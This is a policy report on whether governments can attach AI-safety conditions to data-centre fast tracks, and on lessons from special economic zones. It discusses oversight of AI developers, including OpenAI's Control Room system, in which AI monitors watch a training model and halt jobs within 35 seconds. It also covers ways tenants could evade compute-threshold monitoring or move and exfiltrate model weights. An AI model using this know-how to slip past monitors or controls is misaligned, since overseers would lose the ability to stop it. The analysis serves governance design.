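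By September, the government could no longer ask for anything in exchange for planning permission. If the site's electricity supply was already secure, grid priority gave the government little leverage either. The main thing it could still offer was the electricity discount, which at the North East rate of £14 per MWh would be worth about £61 million a year to a 500 MW site at full load. Officials could still have made the discount depend on a security standard or a list of tenants. Announcing the zone without such terms made that harder, because developers could plan on getting the discount unconditionally.

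Governments have a political reason to choose places where companies already plan to build, because the zone will then look successful. American state governors did something similar with Opportunity Zones, neighbourhoods where investors get federal tax breaks. *CRE Development Potential and the Selection of Opportunity Zones* (Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein, 2026) used records of individual construction projects and found that governors favoured areas where projects were already in planning. A government that wants to attach conditions to a fast track should instead choose places where developers would like to build but can't yet.

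Spotlight also counted the meetings that ministers and senior officials held on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026:

- Businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations at ministers' meetings. Think tanks and research institutes made up 3.6%, and academics 3%.
- Of ministers' meetings with outside groups, 84% were with businesses or their trade associations.
- Permanent secretaries and directors general, the most senior civil servants, held 95% of their meetings with businesses and the rest with regulators.
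- In the three months before the government published the zones' terms in November 2025, all 30 outside organisations that ministers met on AI infrastructure were businesses.

These figures are weaker evidence about bargaining than the dates in the North East, because a government has to meet developers to negotiate with them, and a count of meetings doesn't show what ministers asked for. The released minutes of several meetings, including those with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave, don't mention local or environmental issues, but officials had redacted the minutes. Still, almost everyone ministers met while settling the terms had a commercial interest in fewer conditions. The research institutes met ministers only two working days before the government published the plan that launched the zones.

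According to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Datacentre Policy* (2026), a government spokesperson told the Guardian that data centres should create British jobs and benefit the communities around them, and that ministers meet the companies "to make sure that happens". The government also says it wants to hear from environmental groups and communities, and that local planning already considers community benefits for most proposed data centres. This is a reasonable defence of meeting companies, but it doesn't explain why the government announced the North East zone after the permissions were granted. It also deals only with local benefits and doesn't address duties about AI.

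The report also found that AI companies had hired 38 former ministers, senior officials and advisers. Someone in government who hopes to work for a developer might bargain less hard with it, although the count doesn't show that anyone did. The companies are also putting more effort into persuading politicians. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) uses as its baseline the 42 lobbying contacts about AI in 2022 with British and Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament.

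### When silence means approval

CFG's proposal would take away much of an official's power to refuse. Developers in most of Europe now need decisions from several authorities, with no legal deadline, so an official who wants a concession can hold up the project until the developer agrees. Under the proposal, officials would have about 90 days to check that an application was complete and 180 days to decide on it. If they missed the deadline, the developer could start building.

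An official could still ask for a security plan that the law did not require, but the developer could decline and wait for the deadline. The official could stop the project only by showing that it failed one of the published criteria. CFG designed it this way so that developers would know in advance what they must do. It compares the idea to Spanish reforms for solar power, and cites an estimate that those reforms halved permitting times.

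Automatic approval moves the bargaining to when legislators write the criteria. That could produce firmer duties, because each requirement would apply to every developer and no company could privately negotiate an exemption. Legislators could, for example, require an application to name the main tenant before it counts as complete. But they would have to think of the duty in advance, and amending an EU law takes years.

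Strong security is also hard to assess with a checklist. CFG suggests criteria such as noise limits, water efficiency and energy sources, which an inspector can measure or look up. Experts would have to test a site's defences to find out whether it could resist a foreign intelligence service, and most of those defences don't exist when the developer applies. If an authority had too few experts, it might miss the deadline and approve a poorly protected site by default.

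Legislators could avoid this by limiting automatic approval to land, water and construction permits. The developer could start building after 180 days but would need an explicit decision on security before the site received electricity. That would preserve most of the time saved, since experts could do much of their checking during construction.

Britain has considered automatic approval too. *Powering AI Growth*, by the law firm CMS, describes the idea for AI Growth Zones as "light on local politics and speed by design", although the details were unsettled at the time. The firm thinks the zones' application guidance, which sets minimum requirements for power, water and land, indicates how officials would judge projects. If those requirements became the criteria for automatic approval, a developer could meet all of them without saying anything about AI.

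### Conditions that take time

Conditions can also use up the time a fast track saves. In the example above, each month of delay costs a developer with idle chips about $240 million. A security review that delayed the opening by six months would cancel half the benefit of a year's head start, even if the review were free.

How much bargaining power a fast track gives a government depends on how much time it saves. CFG says that permits take more than 24 months in most member states and cites a European Commission estimate of over 48 months. Cutting that to six months would save between 18 and 42 months, and adding a three-month review would still leave most of that saving. Under the EU's draft law, however, strategic projects would get a permit only six months sooner inside a zone than outside.

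Some security work is slow even when it starts early. IFP wants government agencies to screen everyone with access to sensitive hardware or data at these sites. If the agencies had too few screeners, developers would wait for staff clearances instead of permits. A government that makes screening a condition of the fast track therefore has to pay for enough screeners, or the fast track will be less attractive to developers.

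IFP argues that investors demand higher returns when they can't predict how long an approval will take or what it will require. An official who can invent new conditions for each project has more bargaining power in theory, but the unpredictability makes the fast track less valuable to developers. A government would probably get more out of developers overall by publishing its conditions and fixing the timetable.

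### Developers with their own land and power

A developer that owns a suitable site and generates its own electricity may not need the government's help. The Colossus data centre in Memphis reportedly became operational in about four months, partly because the company bought an abandoned factory that already had most of its permits. IFP describes developers in Oregon who wanted to turn a former tile factory into a data centre. They learned that the local utility would need a lengthy study before connecting them, so they decided to build their own power source.

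This is the strongest objection to relying on zones in the United States, and the campus at Portsmouth, Ohio, supports it, because most of its buildings are planned on private land. But generating power privately has limits too. IFP says a large gas plant takes at least three years to build, and that GE Vernova, the biggest turbine maker, had reportedly sold all its production until after 2030. A developer that hasn't already ordered a turbine could wait longer for one than for a grid connection.

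The American government could use the Defense Production Act to give projects in a zone first access to turbines, transformers and switchgear. Developers outside the zones would then wait longer for this equipment, which could give the government influence even over those that avoid the grid. Hospitals, factories and ordinary power companies would also wait longer, so the government would need a better reason than convenience for AI developers. Requiring strong security in return would help to justify the priority.

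The British government has more control over private generation. According to Bot Mutiny, the government would let even the most strategic sites run temporary power plants only if officials could not find grid capacity in time. A British developer in a hurry would then need the government's approval whether it used the grid or its own turbines. It could still build abroad, and IFP notes that Gulf states offer cheap fuel and have sovereign wealth funds that can pay much of the initial cost.

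### What developers have asked for

OpenAI itself proposed "AI Economic Zones" in its economic blueprint for the United States, according to Goetzel, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School. The company wanted governments to work with industry to speed up permits for data centres and the power plants they need. Its request suggests that even a very well-funded developer can't build as fast as it wants through spending alone.

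In Britain, companies also want help with public opposition. A taskforce that includes Nvidia, Microsoft and Cisco told ministers that they had about 12 months to head off protests against data centres, and asked them to let councils keep more of the tax revenue, according to a Guardian report summarised by Bot Mutiny. Fourteen local campaigns held a joint rally at the Scottish Parliament in September 2026.

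Public opposition could strengthen the government's position, because a reliable permit is worth more to developers when local councils are likely to refuse one. Spotlight on Corruption wants a pause on new zones and data centres until the government has set strict criteria. With a pause, no developer could build without meeting those criteria, so the government could demand much more from each. But developers with a choice of countries might leave, particularly given British electricity prices.

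Opposition also affects what governments ask for. Residents care about noise, water, bills and jobs, and politicians who need their support will ask developers for help with those first. Goetzel advises governors, mayors and university presidents to use the data centre boom to turn their communities into AI hubs. Britain's Data Centre Covenant already includes several such requests, along with one for a contribution to British AI hardware. If a developer will spend only 3% of its capital cost on meeting conditions, a duty to protect models would have to compete with all of these requests for that money.

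## Can a zone permit bind the companies that train and run models there?

A zone permit usually binds the company that builds the data centre or owns the land, so a duty reaches the AI company only if every contract between the two includes it. A government can arrange this, but the arrangement is fragile and works much better for guards and inspections than for control over training.

Planning law can sometimes bind a later occupier without a contract. In England, planning permission normally runs with the land, so its conditions apply to whoever uses the site. But each condition must be relevant to planning and to the development itself, and a duty to report training runs would probably fail that test. The government would do better to attach such a duty to something it grants at its discretion, such as grid priority, a lease or the electricity discount.

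### Passing a duty down the chain

Suppose a government had sped up the Abilene campus's grid connection in return for notice of every very large training run. Its agreement would be with Crusoe, the operator. Crusoe would have to put the notice requirement into its contract with Oracle, the cloud provider, and Oracle would have to put it into its contract with OpenAI, which would send the notices. Lawyers call a term passed down this way a flow-down clause, and governments often use one to make a contractor's suppliers follow the same rules as the contractor.

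The duty can lapse at each step. If Crusoe and Oracle signed their contract before the government set its terms, Crusoe can't add a duty without Oracle's consent. If OpenAI later fails to send a notice, the government has no contract with OpenAI to enforce. Oracle does, but it would have to take action against one of its most valuable customers. A new tenant might sign a contract that omits the clause, and a reseller such as Nebius adds another contract. The campus could also be sold, and the buyer might not take on the seller's promises.

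The government can close most of these gaps by requiring every large tenant to sign a short agreement directly with it before using the chips. IFP would avoid part of the problem in its Special Compute Zones by seeking security commitments from the AI companies as well as the computing firms.

Even a well-drafted chain covers only one site. In a job advertisement, OpenAI describes getting computing capacity from very large cloud companies, firms that rent out data centre space, and other outside operators. A developer with that many suppliers could face a different reporting clause in each contract and run a sensitive job wherever the clause was weakest.

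Companies already plan for reporting duties on water and electricity. King & Spalding advise developers that under S.5054, Senator Warner's bill on data centre disclosure, their project agreements would need to settle who holds each type of data and who reports it. Developers might also need exceptions to the confidentiality clauses in their leases, utility agreements and financing documents. A duty to report training runs could go into the same documents.

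### Notice of training runs

Ansari rates hardware-based governance tools by readiness. "Near-term" tools need engineering but no basic research, while tools that require research and development (R&D) have no working prototype. The readiness ratings below are Ansari's, except the one for the security of model weights.

| Duty | Who carries it out | Readiness | Does having one site help? |
|---|---|---|---|
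| Notice of large training runs | AI company | Usable now | No |
| Know-your-customer (KYC) checks | Cloud provider | Near-term | A little, because there are few customers |
| Security of model weights | Operator, cloud provider and AI company | Basic protection now, the strongest still in research | Yes, for guards, entry controls and vetted staff |
| Checks on chip location | Cloud provider and chipmaker | Near-term in software | No |
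| Reporting built into chips | Chipmaker | Requires R&D | A little, when the site replaces its chips |
| On-site inspection | Government or auditor | Usable now | Yes |

The simplest duty is to tell the government about planned frontier training runs, and Belfield would start there. Later, a company might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually regulators might have to approve the run. Belfield expected the burden to be light, because only a few companies could do such runs, and only once or twice a year.

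That expectation depends on where the threshold is. Belfield described 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. An H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. A 500 MW site with Abilene's hardware has the computing power of about 620,000 H100s, so it could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than five days and pass the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> in about 11 hours. A developer with such a site could cross either threshold during routine experiments, so the threshold would have to rise with the hardware, as Belfield intended.

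A developer can also get a strong model without crossing the threshold. Ansari lists four methods that other researchers have identified:

- fine-tuning an existing model
- transferring abilities from a larger model
- adding parameters to a model after its initial training
- using more compute when the model answers questions.

### Knowing the customer

Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, a cloud provider would find out who owns a customer company, who runs it and why it wants the chips. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required American cloud providers to verify the identities of foreign customers. The checks are straightforward for one provider but harder to coordinate across several, because a customer that one refuses can go to another or split its work among them.

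Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a regulatory threshold. Providers wouldn't need to look at the customer's data or code. At the rate assumed above, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 70 million H100-hours. If a customer split the run equally between two providers, each would count only about 35 million.

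KYC would add little at a site where the government already knows that OpenAI is the tenant. It would be more useful where the named tenant is a reseller, because the reseller would have to identify its own customers. KYC is much harder for inference. As Ansari explains in *Beyond Training*, the company that serves a model may not be the one that trained it, and its customers send huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. A provider can't investigate every chatbot user the way it can investigate one company that wants 100,000 chips for three months.

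### Five levels of security

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from RAND, an American research organisation. It runs from Security Level 1 (SL1) to SL5, and each level describes the attackers its defences should probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the defences should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
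| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations by the most capable states |

Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached SL3. He expected companies to need help from their countries' intelligence agencies to reach the top of the scale.

A single site makes part of this work easier, because one fence and one set of guards can protect every chip on a campus, and the government can concentrate its vetting on the people who enter. But an engineer with remote access can copy weights from another city. Developers also usually keep copies of a model at every site that runs it, so a zone's SL4 defences give little protection to a model also stored at an SL2 site.

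Britain also doesn't yet know how to build the strongest protections. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) asked companies and researchers for ideas on, for example, how to prevent the copying of model weights and detect theft through the fast networks between chips. The government planned to use the answers to shape research and pilot projects. The paper also asked which protections companies could add to an existing data centre and which they would have to build in from the start. Officials need to require the second kind before construction.

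### Chips that report on themselves

Some proposals would collect the evidence from the chips themselves. To verify a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. The signal can't travel faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 150 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

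This is a cheap way to find out whether chips have left a country, but far too imprecise to police a zone. At Portsmouth, Ohio, it couldn't distinguish a chip on federal land from one in a private building across the boundary, though an inspector could by reading serial numbers.

A more ambitious option is to put meters inside the chips to count their operations, so a regulator wouldn't have to rely on the developer's figures. H100s already have counters for operations and network traffic, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and whoever controls the chip's firmware can access them. One alternative is to enclose the AI chip with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out and destroys its secret keys if someone opens the enclosure. Another is to put thousands of small security circuits on the chip itself. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits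 would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need between 18 months and four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A zone could shorten the second wait for its own sites. If a site replaces its chips every four years, its permit could require metered chips at the first replacement after they go on sale. But one 500 MW site needs perhaps 160,000 chips, which may be too small an order to persuade Nvidia to redesign its products.

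### What inspectors can check

Inspection needs no new technology, and it is the duty that gains most from a single large site. A small team can visit one campus repeatedly and get to know its staff and layout. If someone had removed or tampered with 1% of the chips, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the campus had 160,000 chips or a million.

Inspectors can't watch continuously, though, and they can't tell which model is running by looking at a row of identical racks. Belfield suggests combining visits with anonymised usage reports for auditors. In one version, the auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run. But the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is doing. The chip might instead be answering users' questions, so the auditor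 would still have to ask the tenant for an explanation.

### A condition for a 500 MW site

A British government that wanted to use these tools in an AI Growth Zone could make grid priority and the electricity discount depend on terms like these:

1. No company may use more than 5% of the site's chips until it has signed these terms with the government. A tenant that rents chips to others must get the same signature from any customer above that share.
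2. Each signatory tells the AI Security Institute 14 days before it starts a training run that it expects to exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting work at other sites.
3. The operator and the signatories maintain defences at SL3 from the day the site opens, and an independent team tests them every year.
4. Inspectors may enter at 24 hours' notice, check a random sample of chips and compare the cloud provider's usage records with the notices.
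5. If the Institute orders a signatory to stop a job, it does so within one hour. If it refuses, the cloud provider cuts off its access to the chips within 24 hours.
6. The site loses its electricity discount for every day of a breach.

The 5% limit should let small customers avoid the paperwork without leaving a large gap. With Abilene's hardware, a company using 5% of the site would need about three months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

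Suppose a tenant uses the whole site for a run of that size without giving notice. Electricity data wouldn't show whether the site was training a model or running inference. The cloud provider has much better evidence, because it records chip-hours and network use for billing. Software can also recognise training from such data. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten types of model, though researchers haven't systematically tested the software against a customer trying to disguise the work. The Institute wouldn't find out until an inspector compared the records or an employee reported the breach. By then the run would probably be over, since it takes less than five days.

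Clause 4 is therefore too slow. An automatic daily total of each signatory's chip-hours would let the Institute notice the run on its second or third day. The tenant might still deny a breach by claiming that it had expected to stay below the threshold, or that it was running several separate experiments. The Institute would have to examine the tenant's records to settle the dispute.

The Institute could order the tenant to stop the run on the day it noticed. If the tenant refused, the cloud provider would have another 24 hours to act, during which the site could complete a fifth of the run. The financial penalty would be a weak deterrent, because the discount is worth about £288,000 a day at the Scottish rate and full load, while the site's equipment loses around $8 million a day in value whether or not it is used. Disconnecting the site would also affect the other tenants, and perhaps a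 hospital that relies on one of them.

Even an order that halts a training run might only delay it. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so the tenant could move the latest copy to another country and continue there.

A theft of weights would be a harder test. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief could send over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. The tenant's security team would be most likely to notice. The government could help investigate and close the route the thief used, but it couldn't get the copy back. Clause 3 is useful only if the annual test finds the weakness before a thief does and the operator has to fix it.

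### Should data centres watch their customers?

Most of the evidence in these tests would come from the cloud provider, but there are good reasons to hesitate before having it report on its customers. Customers expect their work to stay confidential, and the law often protects that expectation. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act limits what cloud providers may tell the government about their customers without consent or a legal order. European data protection law covers information about identifiable people, including the key staff named in a KYC check.

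A tenant that signs the condition agrees to the disclosures it requires, which answers part of the legal objection, but the users of the tenant's chatbot have not agreed to them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari argues that monitoring individual queries raises sharper privacy problems than monitoring training runs. A zone condition should therefore leave out the content of queries. This would lose little, because chip-hours are enough to detect a large run.

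The provider may also compete with its customer. At Colossus 1, a duty to monitor the tenant would give SpaceXAI an excuse to study when its rival Anthropic trains models and on how many chips. The tenant could avoid this by sending its notices straight to the Institute, so that the provider wouldn't see them. The provider would supply only the totals it already needs for its bills.

Better security also makes monitoring harder. Confidential computing protects data inside the chip from everyone else, including the company that owns the hardware. If it worked across a whole cluster, it would make model weights much harder to steal, but the cloud provider would lose most of its ability to see what the cluster was doing. In principle, the chip could issue a signed statement that a run had stayed below a threshold, without revealing the model. Ansari thinks this still needs R&D before regulators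 could rely on it for large clusters. Until then, a government's demands for strong confidentiality and detailed monitoring may conflict.

A central record of which building trains which model would help a spy choose a target. The Institute would have to protect that record at least as well as the tenants protect their weights.

### Rules that follow the model

Governments can put duties directly on the AI company instead of relying on landlords and cloud providers to pass them on by contract. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows that such laws can change what a developer does. The company wrote it partly for models under the EU AI Act, and the document relies on legal compute thresholds that OpenAI's own risk framework doesn't use.

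The American government has chosen a voluntary approach. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners.

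The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval for developing or releasing a model. That doesn't rule out every condition in a federal lease, but officials would need authority from another law to impose one.

U.S. Senator Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061) would require developers to give the NSA access to frontier models at least 21 days before release, and would create a public register of these models. The bill covers models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, however much compute went into them. This avoids compute thresholds that become outdated as hardware improves, but a developer may not know whether the bill covers its model until someone has tested it.

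The NSA could not block a release, and the developer could ignore the security guidance it shared. King & Spalding point out that the bill doesn't require developers to delay release until the tests finish, or provide a way to settle disagreements about the results. A developer that failed to give access would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

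Still, S.5061 would apply to a model trained in a private building in Ohio or a leased one in Norway, which no American zone permit could do. Its main gap is that the duty begins with a release, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without telling the NSA. The condition for the 500 MW site would cover that model from 14 days before training, so the two kinds of rule could complement each other.

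A bill in the House of Representatives would give the government the power to stop a model. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. According to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026), the bill would apply to models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. That is more than 50 times what the site in the example would lose if its electricity discount were withdrawn. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that in late November Lieu still wanted Congress to pass the bill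 before the session ended.

### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

At least one developer already has much of what it would need to carry out such an order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs across the company's infrastructure. The system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Control Room works. Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a problem, they can raise an alarm or send the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. Refusals can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone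 tampers with it, the software refuses all requests for output until the service returns.

A data centre operator can cut the power to a building, but it doesn't know which of the thousands of jobs inside is dangerous, and part of the same job may be running in another state. OpenAI can stop that job everywhere and leave the others running. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranges the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release, rather than by site.

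Control Room has limits as a tool of government. It covers research, and OpenAI handles its public services separately. It stops models from producing output. That should halt training that depends on a model's own attempts at a task, but it is unclear from the published description whether it would stop a run in which a model only learns from existing text. OpenAI also decides when to use it. An official who wanted to stop a job would have to persuade the company or have the legal right to order it, as in clause 5 of the condition or the Kill Switch Act.

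An official who gave such an order would also want proof that the company had obeyed, and the site could provide some. If a job using most of a 500 MW campus stopped, power demand should fall sharply within minutes, and the operator's meter would record the drop without the tenant's help. If the job used only 2% of the chips, the drop could be too small to distinguish from normal variation, and an inspector would need the cloud provider's records.

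## What happened to rules inside special economic zones?

Governments have often enforced rules less strictly inside special economic zones (SEZs) than outside them. Counterfeiters have used free trade zones that customs officers seldom inspected, and Bangladesh still denies workers in its export zones the trade unions that other workers can form. But zones don't always weaken oversight. In Jordan, where factories stood to lose American customers, outside inspectors monitored the garment exporters for 15 years, and forced labour became much rarer.

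### Thousands of zones with ordinary growth

According to UNCTAD's *Global competition for investment prompts a surge in special economic zones*, the number of SEZs grew from about 4,000 to nearly 5,400 in five years, and governments were planning at least 500 more. China had 2,543 in 2019, as the clothing trade publication Just Style reported, or nearly half the world's total.

The World Bank's *Special Economic Zones* (2017) used satellite measurements of night-time light to estimate economic activity in 346 zones in 22 countries. Between 2007 and 2012, most zones grew at about the same rate as the country around them. The successful ones grew fastest in their early years and then slowed. Tax breaks made little difference to growth, and labour-intensive zones did better than high-tech ones. Nearby areas benefited too, but the effect fell sharply beyond 20 km.

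The sample may make zones look more successful than they are, because the researchers left out those that never took off. They also excluded very large zones. Shenzhen, China's best-known success, opened in 1980 on about 327 square kilometres next to Hong Kong, more than 30 times the study's size limit. It was then a mostly rural border area and now has over 17 million residents. The World Bank's researchers warn against copying such cases, because their success may have depended on local conditions and most earlier studies had looked only at successful zones.

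A government that relaxes its rules to attract companies to a zone therefore can't count on exceptional growth in return.

### Counterfeit goods in free trade zones

A free trade zone is an SEZ that goods can enter without the usual import duties and usually without most customs procedures. This saves honest traders time and money, but it gives counterfeiters a place to make, store or reroute goods with little risk of inspection. Counterfeit and pirated goods made up as much as 2.5% of world trade in 2013, according to OECD and EUIPO's *Why Do Countries Export Fakes?* (2018). The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, and EUIPO is the EU's intellectual property office.

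*Trade in Counterfeit Goods and Free Trade Zones* compared economies' counterfeit exports with the number and size of their zones, using data from half a million customs seizures (Just Style, *Free trade zones used to traffic counterfeit goods*). EUIPO (2018) reported that one additional zone was associated with a 5.9% increase in the value of an economy's counterfeit exports. A 1% increase in the number of firms in the zones was associated with a 0.29% increase, and a 1% increase in employees with a 0.21% increase.

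EUIPO concluded that zones had become a useful tool for counterfeiters. That is plausible, but a correlation can't establish it. Governments tend to put free trade zones near busy ports, where more counterfeit goods would pass through anyway. Seizures also depend on where customs officers look. If they search more shipments from places with many zones, they will find more fakes from those places.

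The 5.9% is also an average that can't hold for every country. If the effect compounded, ten extra zones would raise counterfeit exports by 77%, and a hundred would multiply them by about 300. The estimate is reasonable evidence that zones and counterfeiting are correlated, but a poor basis for predicting what a particular new zone would do.

### Rules on paper since 2019

In October 2019 the OECD recommended that governments make their free trade zones more transparent. It said officials should be able to demand records and inspect goods at any time, and companies should tell them who their clients are. It also wrote a voluntary code of conduct for the zones and asked governments to apply stricter checks to shipments from zones that didn't follow the code. The stricter checks would give those zones a commercial reason to adopt it.

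OECD (2025) reviewed what happened after the recommendation. Of the 39 governments and other bodies that had adopted it, 20 answered the OECD's survey, and 12 of those had relevant zones or laws.

| Measure | Respondents reporting it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Officials can demand records and inspect goods or activities at any time | 12 |
| Officials supervise the zone's perimeter, entrances and exits | 10 |
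| If a company's client is an agent, the company has to say whom the agent represents | 8 |
| Companies have to be physically in the zone and name their clients | 6 |
| People convicted of economic or financial crimes can't operate in the zone | 6 |
| The government encourages zones to adopt the code of conduct | 4 |

Most of this can't be credited to the recommendation, because the legal powers that respondents described were in place before 2019. The governments were also reporting on themselves, and their answers show what officials are allowed to do, not how often they do it. The OECD points out that police and customs officers often wrongly believe they have no authority inside a zone, so they may not use the inspection powers they have.

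Some countries have gone further than general powers by requiring digital records. Operators in Colombia's zones must keep records detailed enough to show what is inside at any given time. Britain requires similar records and lets its tax authority see them on request. Officials there review the data by hand and use any errors they find to decide whom to check next.

The OECD has also developed a certification scheme in which outside auditors check whether a zone follows the code. Barcelona's free trade zone was the first to pass, and the auditors found no breaches. But well-run zones have the most to gain from volunteering for an audit, so Barcelona's result is weak evidence about the zones that counterfeiters prefer.

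It is hard to tell whether any of this has reduced counterfeiting. About 65% of seizures now involve small parcels and mail, according to the OECD's *Global trade in fake goods reached USD 467 billion* (2025), because counterfeiters have moved towards shipping methods that customs officers inspect less. Stricter zone rules might therefore push some of the trade elsewhere without ending it.

### Free ports and hidden owners

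Free trade zones can also help people hide money. One example is the free port, a warehouse where owners can keep paintings, wine or gold and pay no import taxes until the goods leave. The warehouse company knows who rents each room, but the renter may be an agent or a shell company. A criminal could buy a painting with stolen money, store it for years and sell it without moving it or revealing who owned it.

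The OECD's review lists money laundering among the abuses of zones but doesn't estimate how much occurs in them. Only half of the 12 respondents to its survey barred people convicted of economic or financial crimes from their zones. Türkiye's power to do so comes from a law on terrorist financing and is limited to the country's system for freezing terrorists' assets, so it wouldn't bar someone convicted of fraud unrelated to terrorism.

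The EU's 2018 anti-money-laundering rules address part of the problem by requiring free ports that store art to check their customers when a transaction is worth €10,000 or more. Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers use the same approach and have the same weakness, since an agent can stand between a free port and the art's owner just as a reseller can stand between a cloud provider and the end user.

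Records are more useful when several authorities can compare them. Colombia's tax and customs authority has developed agreements to exchange information with the country's financial intelligence unit and works with prosecutors on major investigations. A customs officer might see nothing wrong with an expensive painting that belongs to a small company, while a financial investigator might notice that the company has no income.

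### Two labour laws in Bangladesh

UNCTAD found that looser rules in SEZs have mostly concerned labour. Some zones allowed insecure contracts or discouraged unions. Others kept the national rules on health and safety but enforced them less. Many of the jobs were still formal and paid relatively well by local standards.

Bangladesh's general labour laws don't apply in export processing zones or economic zones, according to Chambers and Partners' *Investing In... 2026* (2026), a legal guide for investors. More than half a million workers come under a separate 2019 act instead. According to Asian Labour Review's *A Game Changer?*, they can form welfare associations but not trade unions.

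The Bangladesh Export Processing Zones Authority (BEPZA) attracts investors to these zones and also oversees labour relations there, including the creation of welfare associations. This gives it a conflict of interest, because it has to deal with any complaint a union organiser makes about a large foreign investor that BEPZA persuaded to come.

In July 2026 the country director of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, visited the zone in Dhaka. BEPZA's *ILO Country Director Praises Workers' Welfare and Labour Management in Dhaka EPZ* (2026) reports that he commended its work on employees' well-being. The praise may well be deserved, but BEPZA's chairman welcomed him and a zone official briefed him, so the visit can't replace an inspection. Good welfare services also don't give workers the right to a union.

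Foreign pressure has changed Bangladesh's general labour law faster than the law for its zones. In 2019, workers' organisations from five countries filed a complaint with the ILO about labour inspection and union rights in Bangladesh, according to The Financial Express' *Govt urges withdrawal of complaint over non-compliance with ILO conventions* (2025). Bangladesh agreed a reform plan in 2021, and its parliament amended the general law in April 2026. Singsit (2026) reported in *UNI welcomes Bangladesh labour law reform boosting union rights* that a union previously needed the support of 20% of a company's workforce. In a company with up to 300 workers, a union now needs only 20 members.

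This makes organising easier in a factory of 300 workers, where a union once needed 60 members, but harder in a factory of 50, where the requirement has risen from 10 members to 20. A trade unionist quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ITUC removes Bangladesh from world's 10 worst countries for workers' rights* made a similar complaint about small factories.

Workers in the zones haven't gained even that much. In its statement of 30 March, *ILO Governing Body, 356th session* (2026), the European Union noted that Bangladesh was still working on its zone labour act and urged it to hurry. According to the Resource Centre's summary, the International Trade Union Confederation's 2026 assessment found that zone workers were still systematically denied the right to form and join unions.

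Bangladesh's largest customers now have more ways to press for change. The EU links its trade preferences to labour and human rights (SANEM, *Compliance to competitiveness*, 2026), and the United States can block goods made with forced labour. In a trade agreement signed in February 2026, Bangladesh also promised the United States to fully protect union rights, "including in export processing zones" (USTR, *The United States and Bangladesh Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*). In exchange, the United States would cut its general tariff on Bangladeshi goods from 20% to 19% and exempt some clothing from it (Singsit, 2026).

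The promise is specific but not secure. The *Bangladesh - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) lets either government withdraw on 60 days' notice. It takes effect only after both governments complete their legal procedures, and Bangladesh's parliament would still have to change the zone law.

### How Jordan's factories came under inspection

Jordan's garment industry began with a trade privilege. In 1996 the US Congress created Qualifying Industrial Zones, from which factories could export to the United States duty-free if their products met rules on local and Israeli content. A free trade agreement followed in 2001. Jordan's clothing exports rose from $7.8 million in 1999 to $1.25 billion in 2018, according to *Working Conditions, Transparency, and Compliance in Global Value Chains* (Robertson 2019). Migrants, mostly from Asia, did much of the work.

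In 2006 an American campaign group, the National Labor Committee, published evidence of beatings, rape and torture in the Jordanian factories. Some employers had taken workers' passports, making it hard for the workers to leave. Exports dropped sharply. Jordan's government increased inspections, closed some factories and brought criminal charges against managers. It then joined the American government in asking for outside help.

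The result was Better Work Jordan, a programme that the ILO ran with the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group. From 2010, every garment factory that exported under the free trade agreement had to take part. The programme had several elements:

- Inspectors assessed each factory about once a year, using a list of around 250 questions. They came unannounced and together with the labour ministry, as Better Work Jordan's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) describes.
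- Advisers helped managers fix what the inspectors had found, and trained staff.
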